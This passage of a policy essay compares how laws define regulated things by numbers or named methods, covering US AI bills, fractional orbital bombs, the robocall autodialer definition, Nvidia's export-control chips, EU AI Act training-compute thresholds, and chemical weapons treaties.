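Three proposals led the debate in Congress in the autumn of 2026, and none has become law. The best documented is the *FRONTIER Act*, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte. Its July text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps California's figures and single-incident requirement. It adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the causes, so it also covers hackers who supervise a model, provided that the help is not publicly available. Theft of a model's weights and "loss of control" would no longer have to cause injury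 to be reportable. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore be reportable, though the text does not define loss of control.

Another part of the July text makes the calculation problem worse. Licensed private assessors would check whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Assessors could not determine this by observation alone, because they would have to weigh a guess about an unprecedented disaster against a forecast of commercial and scientific gains.

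A draft bill by the AI company Anthropic would raise a similar difficulty. It would let the government block a model that threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California uses those figures to define what a company must study, but under the bill the government would have to show that a particular model is likely to cause that much harm.

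Other proposals rely less on a stated quantity of harm. In September senators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, as Transformer reported in December 2026. It would not have stopped the July tests, because OpenAI was not releasing the research model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face would have had a claim for its losses, even if they were far below a billion dollars.

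## Bans tied to a number or a named method

Nobody can yet calculate the risks that recent AI laws describe. Technical definitions avoid this problem because people can already check a flight path or a chip's speed, but engineers can build something that falls just outside the wording.

### Bombs that stop short of a full orbit

Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, forbids states to "place in orbit around the Earth" any object carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, but does not define "orbit".

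The Soviet Union was already testing a weapon that would make the word matter. In *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, Hughes (1967), the State Department's intelligence chief, dated the first tests to December 1965 and the first attempt in an orbital mode to September 1966, four months before the treaty opened for signature. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls on its target. The Soviet weapon entered an orbit about 100 miles up, and a rocket slowed it before it completed one orbit, so that it dropped. It could approach the United States from the south, avoiding the early-warning radars, but it was less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a smaller warhead.

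The US defence secretary told reporters about the system on 3 November 1967 and said it broke no agreement because "this is a fractional orbit, not a full orbit" (*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967). The next day Edward Welsh, who ran the government's space council, objected in a memo to the White House that the treaty doesn't contain the word "full". In his view, an object is in orbit once its height and speed would carry it round the Earth, even if someone brings it down early.

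Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, conceded that Welsh was right about the physics but thought the drafters had never meant to cover such a weapon. He cleared the Soviet Union mainly because nobody had evidence that the test flights carried a nuclear warhead, and the treaty does not forbid testing a system that could carry one. The State Department then went further, telling all American embassies in a cable that even a test with a live warhead would be lawful because the warhead would not complete an orbit.

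The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* offers another reading, drawn partly from a statement that White House staff drafted for use in the Senate. On this view the treaty bans keeping nuclear weapons in space during peacetime, and a weapon launched only in war is no different from an ordinary missile. The readings disagree about which weapons the ban covers:

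| What "place in orbit" requires | Warhead that lands before one circuit | Warhead that circles three times in wartime | Armed satellite in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full circuit (McNamara) | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Peacetime stationing (The Space Review) | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Orbital height and speed (Welsh) | Inside | Inside | Inside |

The American reading also suited American plans. The Space Review points out that the United States was about to build defensive missiles whose nuclear warheads would explode in space, and that it already had a nuclear-armed rocket for destroying satellites. A broad reading of Article IV might have raised questions about both. The Soviet Union put its weapon into service in 1968 and eventually had 18 launchers.

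The two countries fixed this in 1979 with SALT II, an arms control treaty. It bans developing, testing or deploying "systems for placing into Earth orbit" nuclear weapons, "including fractional orbital missiles" (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*), so the two governments no longer had to argue about the path of a particular flight. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle 12 of the 18 launchers and could convert the other six for missile tests. The word "including" suggests that a fractional orbital missile does place a weapon in orbit, as Welsh had argued twelve years earlier, but according to The Space Review, the clause was an arms control bargain that settled nothing about Article IV.

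The United States never ratified SALT II, but both governments said they would observe it. The United States withdrew that commitment in 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Soviet Union had dismantled its launchers by 1983, probably because the system was obsolete. The named ban therefore held as long as anyone tested it, but it bound only two countries.

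China was not one of them, and on 27 July 2021 it launched a missile carrying a hypersonic glider, a vehicle that manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. According to the Pentagon report quoted in The War Zone's *More Details On China's Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*, the flight covered about 40,000 kilometres, lasted more than 100 minutes and ended inside China. The foreign ministry called the launch a routine test of a reusable spacecraft, according to CSIS's *China Tests Orbital Hypersonic Weapon*.

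SIPRI said that the legality of such weapons depends largely on what "orbiting" means. APLN's *Chinese Fractional Orbital Bombardment* describes a weapon that never completes an orbit as "in transit", even if armed. But the Earth's circumference is also about 40,000 kilometres, so this flight nearly completed the full circuit that McNamara thought would break the treaty. An armed version flying the same route would be much harder to defend legally than the Soviet one. An attack on the United States, however, would cover a shorter distance and still fit McNamara's exception.

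The Defense Intelligence Agency now defines the weapon by that exception. Its chart *Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025) describes a missile that releases its payload "before completing a full orbit". The agency counted none in service but forecast that China would have 60 by 2035 and Russia fewer than 12. Russia is also developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026). Launching it armed and leaving it in orbit would breach Article IV on every reading in the table, but developing it does not, because the article bans only placing the weapon in space.

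### The autodialer that nobody used any more

In 1991 the US Congress restricted automatic dialling in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Telemarketers at the time used machines that called numbers at random or in sequence, which could reach unlisted homes and tie up a hospital's lines one after another. Congress wrote that method into the law by defining an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them (quoted in Levenson, 2021, *Supreme Court Sides with Facebook and Limits Federal Robocall Ban*).

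Marketers later found it more useful to call people whose numbers they already had, and software that dials from a stored list doesn't need a number generator. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that administers the statute, decided that such software could still count as an autodialer, and courts disagreed for years about whether the decision was right.

The case that settled the matter arose from several texts that Facebook sent Noah Duguid in 2014, warning that someone had tried to log in to an account, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) recounts. Duguid said he had no account. Facebook's system had sent the warnings automatically to a number in its database. Duguid's lawyers argued that the words about a generator applied only to "produce", so a device that stored numbers and dialled them qualified. Facebook argued that they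 applied to "store" as well.

All nine justices sided with Facebook in April 2021. *Court says Facebook did not violate anti-spam law* (Romoser, 2021) quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's holding that the capacity to use a random or sequential number generator is "a necessary feature of an autodialer". She also observed that Duguid's reading would make practically every modern mobile phone an autodialer, since a phone stores numbers and can dial them. *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* (Shanor) calls the technology covered by the narrower reading obsolescent. By 2021 the definition could be read to cover either that technology or almost everyone with a mobile phone, and neither reading matched the calls people were complaining about.

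Call volumes didn't rise as much as some consumer groups had feared. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received about 58 billion robocalls in 2019, 46 billion in 2020 and 50 billion in each of the next two years. These figures are a weak test of the ruling because they include scams, which were already illegal, and lawful reminders from pharmacies and schools. Calls with recorded messages also remained restricted. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the TCPA’s Definition of Autodialer* predicted a clearer effect in the courts, where many pending lawsuits would fail.

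Within months, Florida passed a law requiring consent for sales calls made with an automated system for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. The law covered calls to stored lists, but it also covered calls in which a salesperson chose each number by hand and a computer dialed it. After a wave of lawsuits, the legislature changed "or" to "and" in 2023. In January 2024, House Democrats introduced the Do Not Disturb Act, which would have extended the federal rules to calls made from stored lists, but it did not pass.

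The same 1991 statute restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". These words describe what the person answering hears, whatever machine produces it. In February 2024 the commission ruled that they cover AI-generated voices, which Congress probably did not have in mind when it passed the law.

### Chips built to fit the export rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it reached or exceeded limits on both its processing score and its interconnect speed. The processing score was the number of trillions of operations the chip performed each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that have to share their results constantly.

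Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. Its interconnect ran at 600 gigabytes a second, which was the other limit. Nvidia kept the processor unchanged, cut the interconnect to 400 and sold the chip in China as the A800. It did the same with the much faster H100, cutting its interconnect from 900 to 400 to make the H800.

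The slower connection was less of an obstacle than regulators probably hoped. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software written to make the most of the slower connection.

| Date | What the US government measured | Limits | Nvidia's chip for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing score and interconnect, both needed | 4,800 and 600 gigabytes a second | A800 and H800, with interconnects of 400 |
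| October 2023 | Processing score, alone or with density | 4,800, with a lower tier from 2,400 | H20, with a score of 2,368 |
| April 2025 | Memory and interconnect speed, in a letter to Nvidia | The H20's own speeds | RTX Pro 6000D, with slower memory |
| January 2026 | Processing score and memory speed, for case-by-case review | Below 21,000 and 6,500 gigabytes a second | H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800 |

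The October 2023 rule dropped interconnect speed as a test and required a licence for chips scoring 4,800 or more, which covered the A800 and H800. It also added "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area, so that buyers could not avoid the limit by combining many small, powerful chips. The limit also covered Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, which scored about 5,285. Within three months Nvidia was selling a slightly slower version in China, with a score of about 4,707. The rule allowed this because it exempted chips below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres.

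Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line, she would put export controls on it the next day. But Nvidia's H20, which scored about 1 per cent below the 2023 rule's lower tier, stayed on sale without a licence until April 2025. The H20 calculated much more slowly than an H100 but had faster memory, which was not part of the rule's score. Memory often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model. The licence requirement the government imposed in 2025 covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed. Nvidia announced a charge of up to $5.5 billion, largely for chips it had already made or ordered.

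That decision lasted about three months before the government agreed to grant licences. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the far stronger H200, and the following month the Commerce Department adjusted its limits so that the chip met them comfortably. A limit that officials can revise quickly is easier to repair but also easier to relax when policy changes.

### What precision buys

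Nvidia is the only one of these actors that clearly designed a product to fit a legal number. The Soviet weapon was already flying before the treaty opened for signature, so Moscow needed only a favorable interpretation of the text. Telemarketers gave up random dialling mainly because a list of likely customers is worth more. A technical definition can therefore fail because the technology changes, even if no one tries to evade it. Limits on the computation used to train AI models face the risks of both evasion and technological change.

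Governments keep writing such definitions because they give more certainty than broader wording. Nvidia could work out from its own specifications whether the A800 needed a licence and plan production accordingly. The April 2025 letter gave it no such chance to plan, which is partly why the letter cost the company so much.

Precise wording is also easy to check, sometimes from a great distance. McNamara's "full orbit" was poor physics, but radar can show whether an object has gone round the Earth. Radar can't show whether the object carries a warhead, so Keeny's test would have left the United States relying on whatever it knew about Soviet payloads. When a reporter suggested the Soviet Union might break the agreement, McNamara answered that "we will observe it".

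Rivals who distrust each other's judgement can also agree on a number. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and neither government would have let the other decide what counted as a modest improvement to an old one. The negotiators agreed that a missile was new if its length, diameter, launch weight or the weight it could carry differed from the old missile's by more than 5 per cent, or if the number of stages or type of fuel changed at all.

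A limit's usefulness depends on what a designer must give up to stay below it. The Soviet Union's shortcut reduced its weapon's accuracy and warhead size, so McNamara thought it a bad trade-off. To make the A800, Nvidia cut the A100's interconnect speed by a third but kept all of its processing power, so buyers still got most of what the rule was meant to withhold.

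## Training compute as the legal threshold for AI

Several AI laws depend on how much compute was used to train a model. Legislators wanted to regulate the models most likely to gain dangerous abilities, but they couldn't list those abilities in advance and didn't want to wait until a model had one. They used training compute because they could set a numerical threshold for it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives four reasons for using training compute as the legal threshold. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers can estimate the amount before training begins, because they have to reserve the chips. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without learning how the model works. Compute also tracks cost, so the rules fall mainly on firms that can afford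 to follow them.

As training compute rises, a language model's errors in predicting the next word fall along a fairly smooth curve, and its average score over many tasks tends to improve. But Erben and colleagues note that compute is a poor predictor of performance on any single task. This weakens the case for a compute threshold, because legislators are worried about particular skills, such as designing a toxin or breaking into a server.

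### The rules and their figures

President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. *Data-Centric AI Governance*, a 2024 paper, called the 10²⁶ threshold arbitrary. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10²⁶ threshold reappeared in state law.

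| Rule | Threshold | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Report to the federal government | Revoked |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³, as a guide | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵, as a presumption | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
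| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The lower EU figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the Act itself. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to the guidelines, listing those tasks was not feasible, so the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission based the figure on eight models with roughly a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which had taken between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to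 train.

The 10²³ threshold is only a guide, and classification still depends on the Act's functional definition. A system trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10²³ is. The threshold means most developers do not have to argue about whether their models are general-purpose. CERRE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, nevertheless sees compute thresholds as a significant departure from the technology-neutral definition of AI on which the Act was first built.

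### "High-impact capabilities"

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This test is based on capabilities but doesn't specify which ones. "Recorded" seems to refer to measured results, such as scores on standard tests, and the plural "models" suggests that a model can qualify without being the best. The Commission says the required level is not fixed and expects it to rise.

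This kind of comparison can't become outdated, so the drafters did not have to predict what AI would be able to do. However, it measures a model's rank and not its danger. Suppose a model released in 2025 can guide an amateur through making a toxin. A company that trains an equally able model in 2028 could argue that the new model lacks high-impact capabilities because the leading models are far better by then, even though it would be just as useful to the amateur.

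The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities, which is easier to apply than a direct comparison with the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The notification can include evidence that the model is not among the most advanced, such as actual or forecast test scores, but the developer bears the burden of proof. Safety measures don't count as evidence, since the Commission regards a model with good safeguards as still posing the risk. The developer must meet all its obligations while the Commission considers the argument.

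A model below the 10²⁵ threshold is still covered if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. But under the guidelines, only the compute figures trigger the duty to notify for now. If a developer produces a highly capable model with little compute, the Commission has to find out about it some other way.

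### Counting the operations

The guidelines offer two ways to estimate training compute. The first multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved, called utilisation. DeepSeek reported using its H800 chips for about 2.79 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, or 1.0 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. An H800 can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 50 per cent utilisation, which the Commission assumes in its examples, the result is:

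1.0 × 10¹⁰ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 5.0 × 10²⁴ operations

The second method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. The Commission recommends this formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion on each token, so the calculation should use the smaller number. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, the accepted figure and well under the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The accepted figure implies that the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed, not half. Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent.

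Which compute developers have to count matters as much as how they calculate it. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. Suppose a European company trains a model on 4,000 H100 chips for 50 days at 50 per cent utilisation. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a separate reward model scores the attempts, and training reinforces the successful ones. The company also uses text written by an AI model, known as synthetic data, and keeps only the best tenth of it.

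| Step | Operations | Counted? | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | 8.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the reward model | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | No | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing the synthetic data | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | Yes, including discarded text | 1.06 × 10²⁵ |

The model crosses the threshold because of the synthetic data, most of which the company threw away. If only the text it kept counted, the total would be about 9.8 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would not apply. The presumption would also not apply if the company had published the data, because the Commission excludes publicly available synthetic data, reasoning that developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Even with all the synthetic data counted, a 30 per cent margin around the total runs from about 7.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵, so an honest estimate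 could fall on either side of the threshold.

Suppose the company then makes a smaller successor by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, here the parent. The successor's training run takes 5 × 10²³ operations, and the parent uses another 3 × 10²³ to write private training examples. The total is 8 × 10²³, less than a tenth of the threshold, because the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the parent. If they included it, the total would be 1.14 × 10²⁵. The presumption would therefore cover only the parent, even though the successor might perform almost as well.

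Counting the parent model's compute toward the threshold would cause other problems, since a small firm that trains on another company's outputs usually can't know how much compute that company used. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, dealt with this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Companies that modify someone else's model benefit from a similar gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1 per cent. A company could therefore fine-tune a public model to be much better at hacking and stay far below the limit.

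### How many models cross the threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, and its 95th percentile is 306. For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the median is 81 and the 95th percentile is 148. The paper's growth rates imply that about 77 models will be above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2026. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross that threshold within months.

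The EU unit that evaluates these models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even if some of the 77 models are never sold in Europe, 36 people could hardly test the rest thoroughly. Erben and colleagues recommended concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raising the threshold to 10²⁶, because 10²⁵ would also cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

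Figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) show that raising the threshold has a drawback. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (California, New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
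| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model when it came out in August 2025. If the estimate is right, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed one of the most advanced models in the world. In California, OpenAI would still have to publish a safety framework if it had trained any other model above 10²⁶, because that duty applies to the developer. But the duty to publish a report before releasing a new model applies only to models above the threshold.

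Outsiders also have trouble checking how much compute was used to train a model. *Data-Centric AI Governance* found that most well-known commercial developers did not disclose it, so counts of models above a threshold depend heavily on estimates like Epoch AI's.

### Ability that training compute does not measure

Developers can now improve a model after its main training run, or while it is answering a question. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to describe a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute on each answer. A model with that capability could therefore fall below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold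 and the 10²⁶ threshold that California and New York use. Ansari points out that the EU Act and the US order placed no obligations on inference, the running of a trained model. The EU counts the compute a model uses to write private training data toward its threshold, but not the compute it uses to answer customers.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and released it in January 2025, when it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of R1's compute went to training after the main run, which would put the total near 4 × 10²⁴, less than half the EU threshold. DeepSeek also published the weights, so other developers could add to its abilities at little cost. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that training a model to reason can take very little extra compute and still bring large gains.

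Ansari concludes that it is "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability. That is right if "determines" means that nothing else matters. However, a developer that uses the same methods with more compute still tends to get a better model, and Erben and colleagues observe that companies have usually used efficiency gains to train larger models instead of cutting their compute. So a very large training run remains a good sign that a model deserves attention, but a small one is no longer good evidence that a model is harmless. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if models below it are not dangerous and advanced models need large clusters of chips that governments monitor.

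*The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI company Cohere, adds that capability is not the same as risk. For example, a less capable model with access to a hospital's records could do more harm than a more capable one without that access.

### The threshold as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that the number should not be treated as a measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which shares its title with the later European study, recommends using it as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and regulators should use the results to decide what else is necessary. Ansari accepts this role for the threshold, although he thinks governments also need rules for models in use.

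The EU's presumption has a good defence against the charge that it covers too many models. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, and can argue that the presumption is wrong. But the threshold also has to miss few dangerous models, and letting developers challenge the presumption doesn't help with that. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold could help, if the Commission learns about them in time.

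Article 51 also directs the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act as technology develops. A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts under powers the EU legislature has given it, and the Parliament or the member states can block it. This is much faster than amending the Act. There is precedent for regular updates. According to *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, the United States in the 1990s controlled exports of "high-performance computers" above 195 million theoretical operations a second. Computers improved so quickly that the government had to change the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective.

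The Commission has been slower to revise its threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (July 2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported revising it and adding a way to rebut the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year, but in April Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to a change. In September, the text of Article 51 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

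There are good reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The reasons to raise it are that the number of models is growing, the regulator has limited staff, and society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous. The right direction depends on whether the threshold is meant to identify the leading models or every model that can do a certain kind of harm. The term "high-impact capabilities" suggests the first aim, while a law against a particular danger would need the second.

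Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or having it move automatically, for instance by keeping it at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, which would cover GPT-5 but not GPT-4. An automatic threshold fits the EU's relative definition well, but developers would find it harder to plan, because a competitor's training run could change their legal status. It would also rely on companies disclosing their largest runs.

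### Measuring the company instead

Another approach is to regulate developers based on their size or spending, regardless of what their individual models are like. Adams and colleagues compare compute thresholds to the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. California's SB 53 already combines a company test with a compute threshold, reserving its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The vetoed SB 1047 would have used spending instead of revenue, covering a model only if its training had also cost more than $100 million.

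Revenue is easy to check, and engineers cannot lower it by finding a better training method. A rule based on the company alone would also cover its distilled models, reasoning models and unreleased research models without anyone counting training operations. Such a rule suits duties that concern the whole organisation, such as protecting weights from theft or letting employees report problems safely.

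Revenue is a poor guide to who might build something dangerous. A laboratory can raise billions from investors and have no revenue, and DeepSeek showed that a fairly small company can produce a leading model. Spending on AI research would be a better measure, though companies would have some freedom in deciding which costs to call research. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with both high compute and high revenue, so a company can avoid those duties by staying below either threshold.

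Some researchers would keep a rule about models but have it measure more than training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* favours including inference in any measure of a model's performance. This is hard to put into practice because a developer knows roughly how much compute training will take but not how much each customer will later use for an answer. A law could limit the compute a service uses per request, but customers who run a public model on their own machines could ignore the limit.

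### From testing to prohibition

Compute thresholds are also spreading to proposals that would ban training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a set number of operations, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold range. The lowest limit would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, while the highest would have allowed all four models in the table above. The proposal with the lowest limit would also ban more than 10²³ operations of training after the main run, which would address some of the gains from reinforcement learning. In the US Congress, the Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026).

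The defence of the threshold as a filter does not apply to these proposals. A developer that crosses the EU threshold by mistake can test the model and show the Commission the results. Under a ban on training, the model would not exist, so the developer could offer only a forecast of its capabilities.

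## Chemical weapons, banned four times in different words

The 1993 treaty against chemical weapons backs its lists of named chemicals with a general rule, much as the EU's rules for AI models back a compute threshold with a broader test of ability. Governments settled on this design after three earlier texts, each of which left a problem for later drafters.

| Text | What it describes | What it forbids | Main difficulty |
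|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration, 1899 | Projectiles whose "sole object" is to spread harmful gas | Use in war | Shells with a second function, and gas released without a shell |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Poisonous "or other gases" and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices" | Use in war | Tear gas and herbicides |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germs and toxins of types and in quantities with no peaceful justification | Making and keeping | No inspectors |
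| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Every toxic chemical, unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose | Making, keeping, transferring and using | False claims of a permitted purpose |

### A ban on one kind of shell

Gas weapons were already feasible when governments met at The Hague in 1899, since factories made chlorine in bulk, but no army had a working gas shell. Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, refused to support the declaration partly for that reason, arguing that the conference would be voting without knowing what such shells could do.

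The first loophole was the word "sole". In October 1914 German gunners at Neuve Chapelle fired shells containing shrapnel bullets packed in an irritant powder. Because the shells also scattered bullets, a lawyer could argue that spreading the irritant was not their sole object. The same defence was available for the shells German forces fired at Russian troops at Bolimów in January 1915, which combined a tear agent with explosive. According to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, the chemicals were ineffective both times.

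That defence would have been weaker without the word "sole", because a shell with two functions still has spreading gas as an object. The notice that the UK Foreign Office (1907) published when Britain joined the declaration in 1907 quoted the promise in English without that word. But the authentic text was French, and it says "but unique", meaning a single aim.

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened steel cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* gives an estimate of 150 to 168 tonnes. A month later, a member of the House of Commons asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, conceded that the terms of the 1899 Hague declaration covered only projectiles, but added that "the diffusion of the gases was the object of the prohibition"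 (Hansard, 1915). Britain released chlorine from cylinders at Loos that September.

A stronger legal argument against the cylinders came from the Hague Regulations, also of 1899, which forbade "poison or poisoned weapons" in general. An introductory note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* describes the declaration as an application of that older rule to one kind of weapon. But having a special rule for shells made it easier to argue that the general rule did not cover gas. A narrow ban can weaken a broad one in this way, because readers ask why the drafters needed both.

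Germany's official press defence, the *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915), accused France of having used gas first and printed a French war ministry memo from February as proof, rather than relying on these fine points. The declaration would have lapsed in 1917 in any case. Under the text in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, it stopped binding anyone once a country that had not accepted it joined one of the warring sides, as the United States did that year.

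### Tear gas and the word "other"

The 1925 Geneva Protocol dropped both "projectiles" and "sole object". Most of its wording came from the Treaty of Versailles, and the phrase "analogous liquids" covered mustard gas, which despite its name is an oily liquid that blisters the skin.

The 1925 wording also covered weapons invented later. German chemists discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936. Nerve agents stop the body from switching off signals between nerves and muscles, so victims lose control of their breathing. Iraq used tabun and mustard gas against Iran in the 1980s, and in 1986 the UN Security Council deplored the use of chemical weapons in that war as contrary to the Protocol. Governments were applying the wording to a class of weapon that did not exist when it was written, which is good evidence of foresight.

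The Protocol was less clear about mild chemicals. The English phrase "other gases" could mean every gas, but the equally authentic French text uses "similaires", which suggests only gases that resemble poisons. Britain declared in 1930 that the ban included tear gas, and France agreed.

American forces in Vietnam used large amounts of a tear gas called CS, often to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975, but it said it respected the Protocol's principles, so it still had to defend its reading of the words. American diplomats argued that it made no sense to forbid soldiers to use against an enemy what police used on their own citizens. They made a similar argument about herbicides, which farmers sprayed on weeds.

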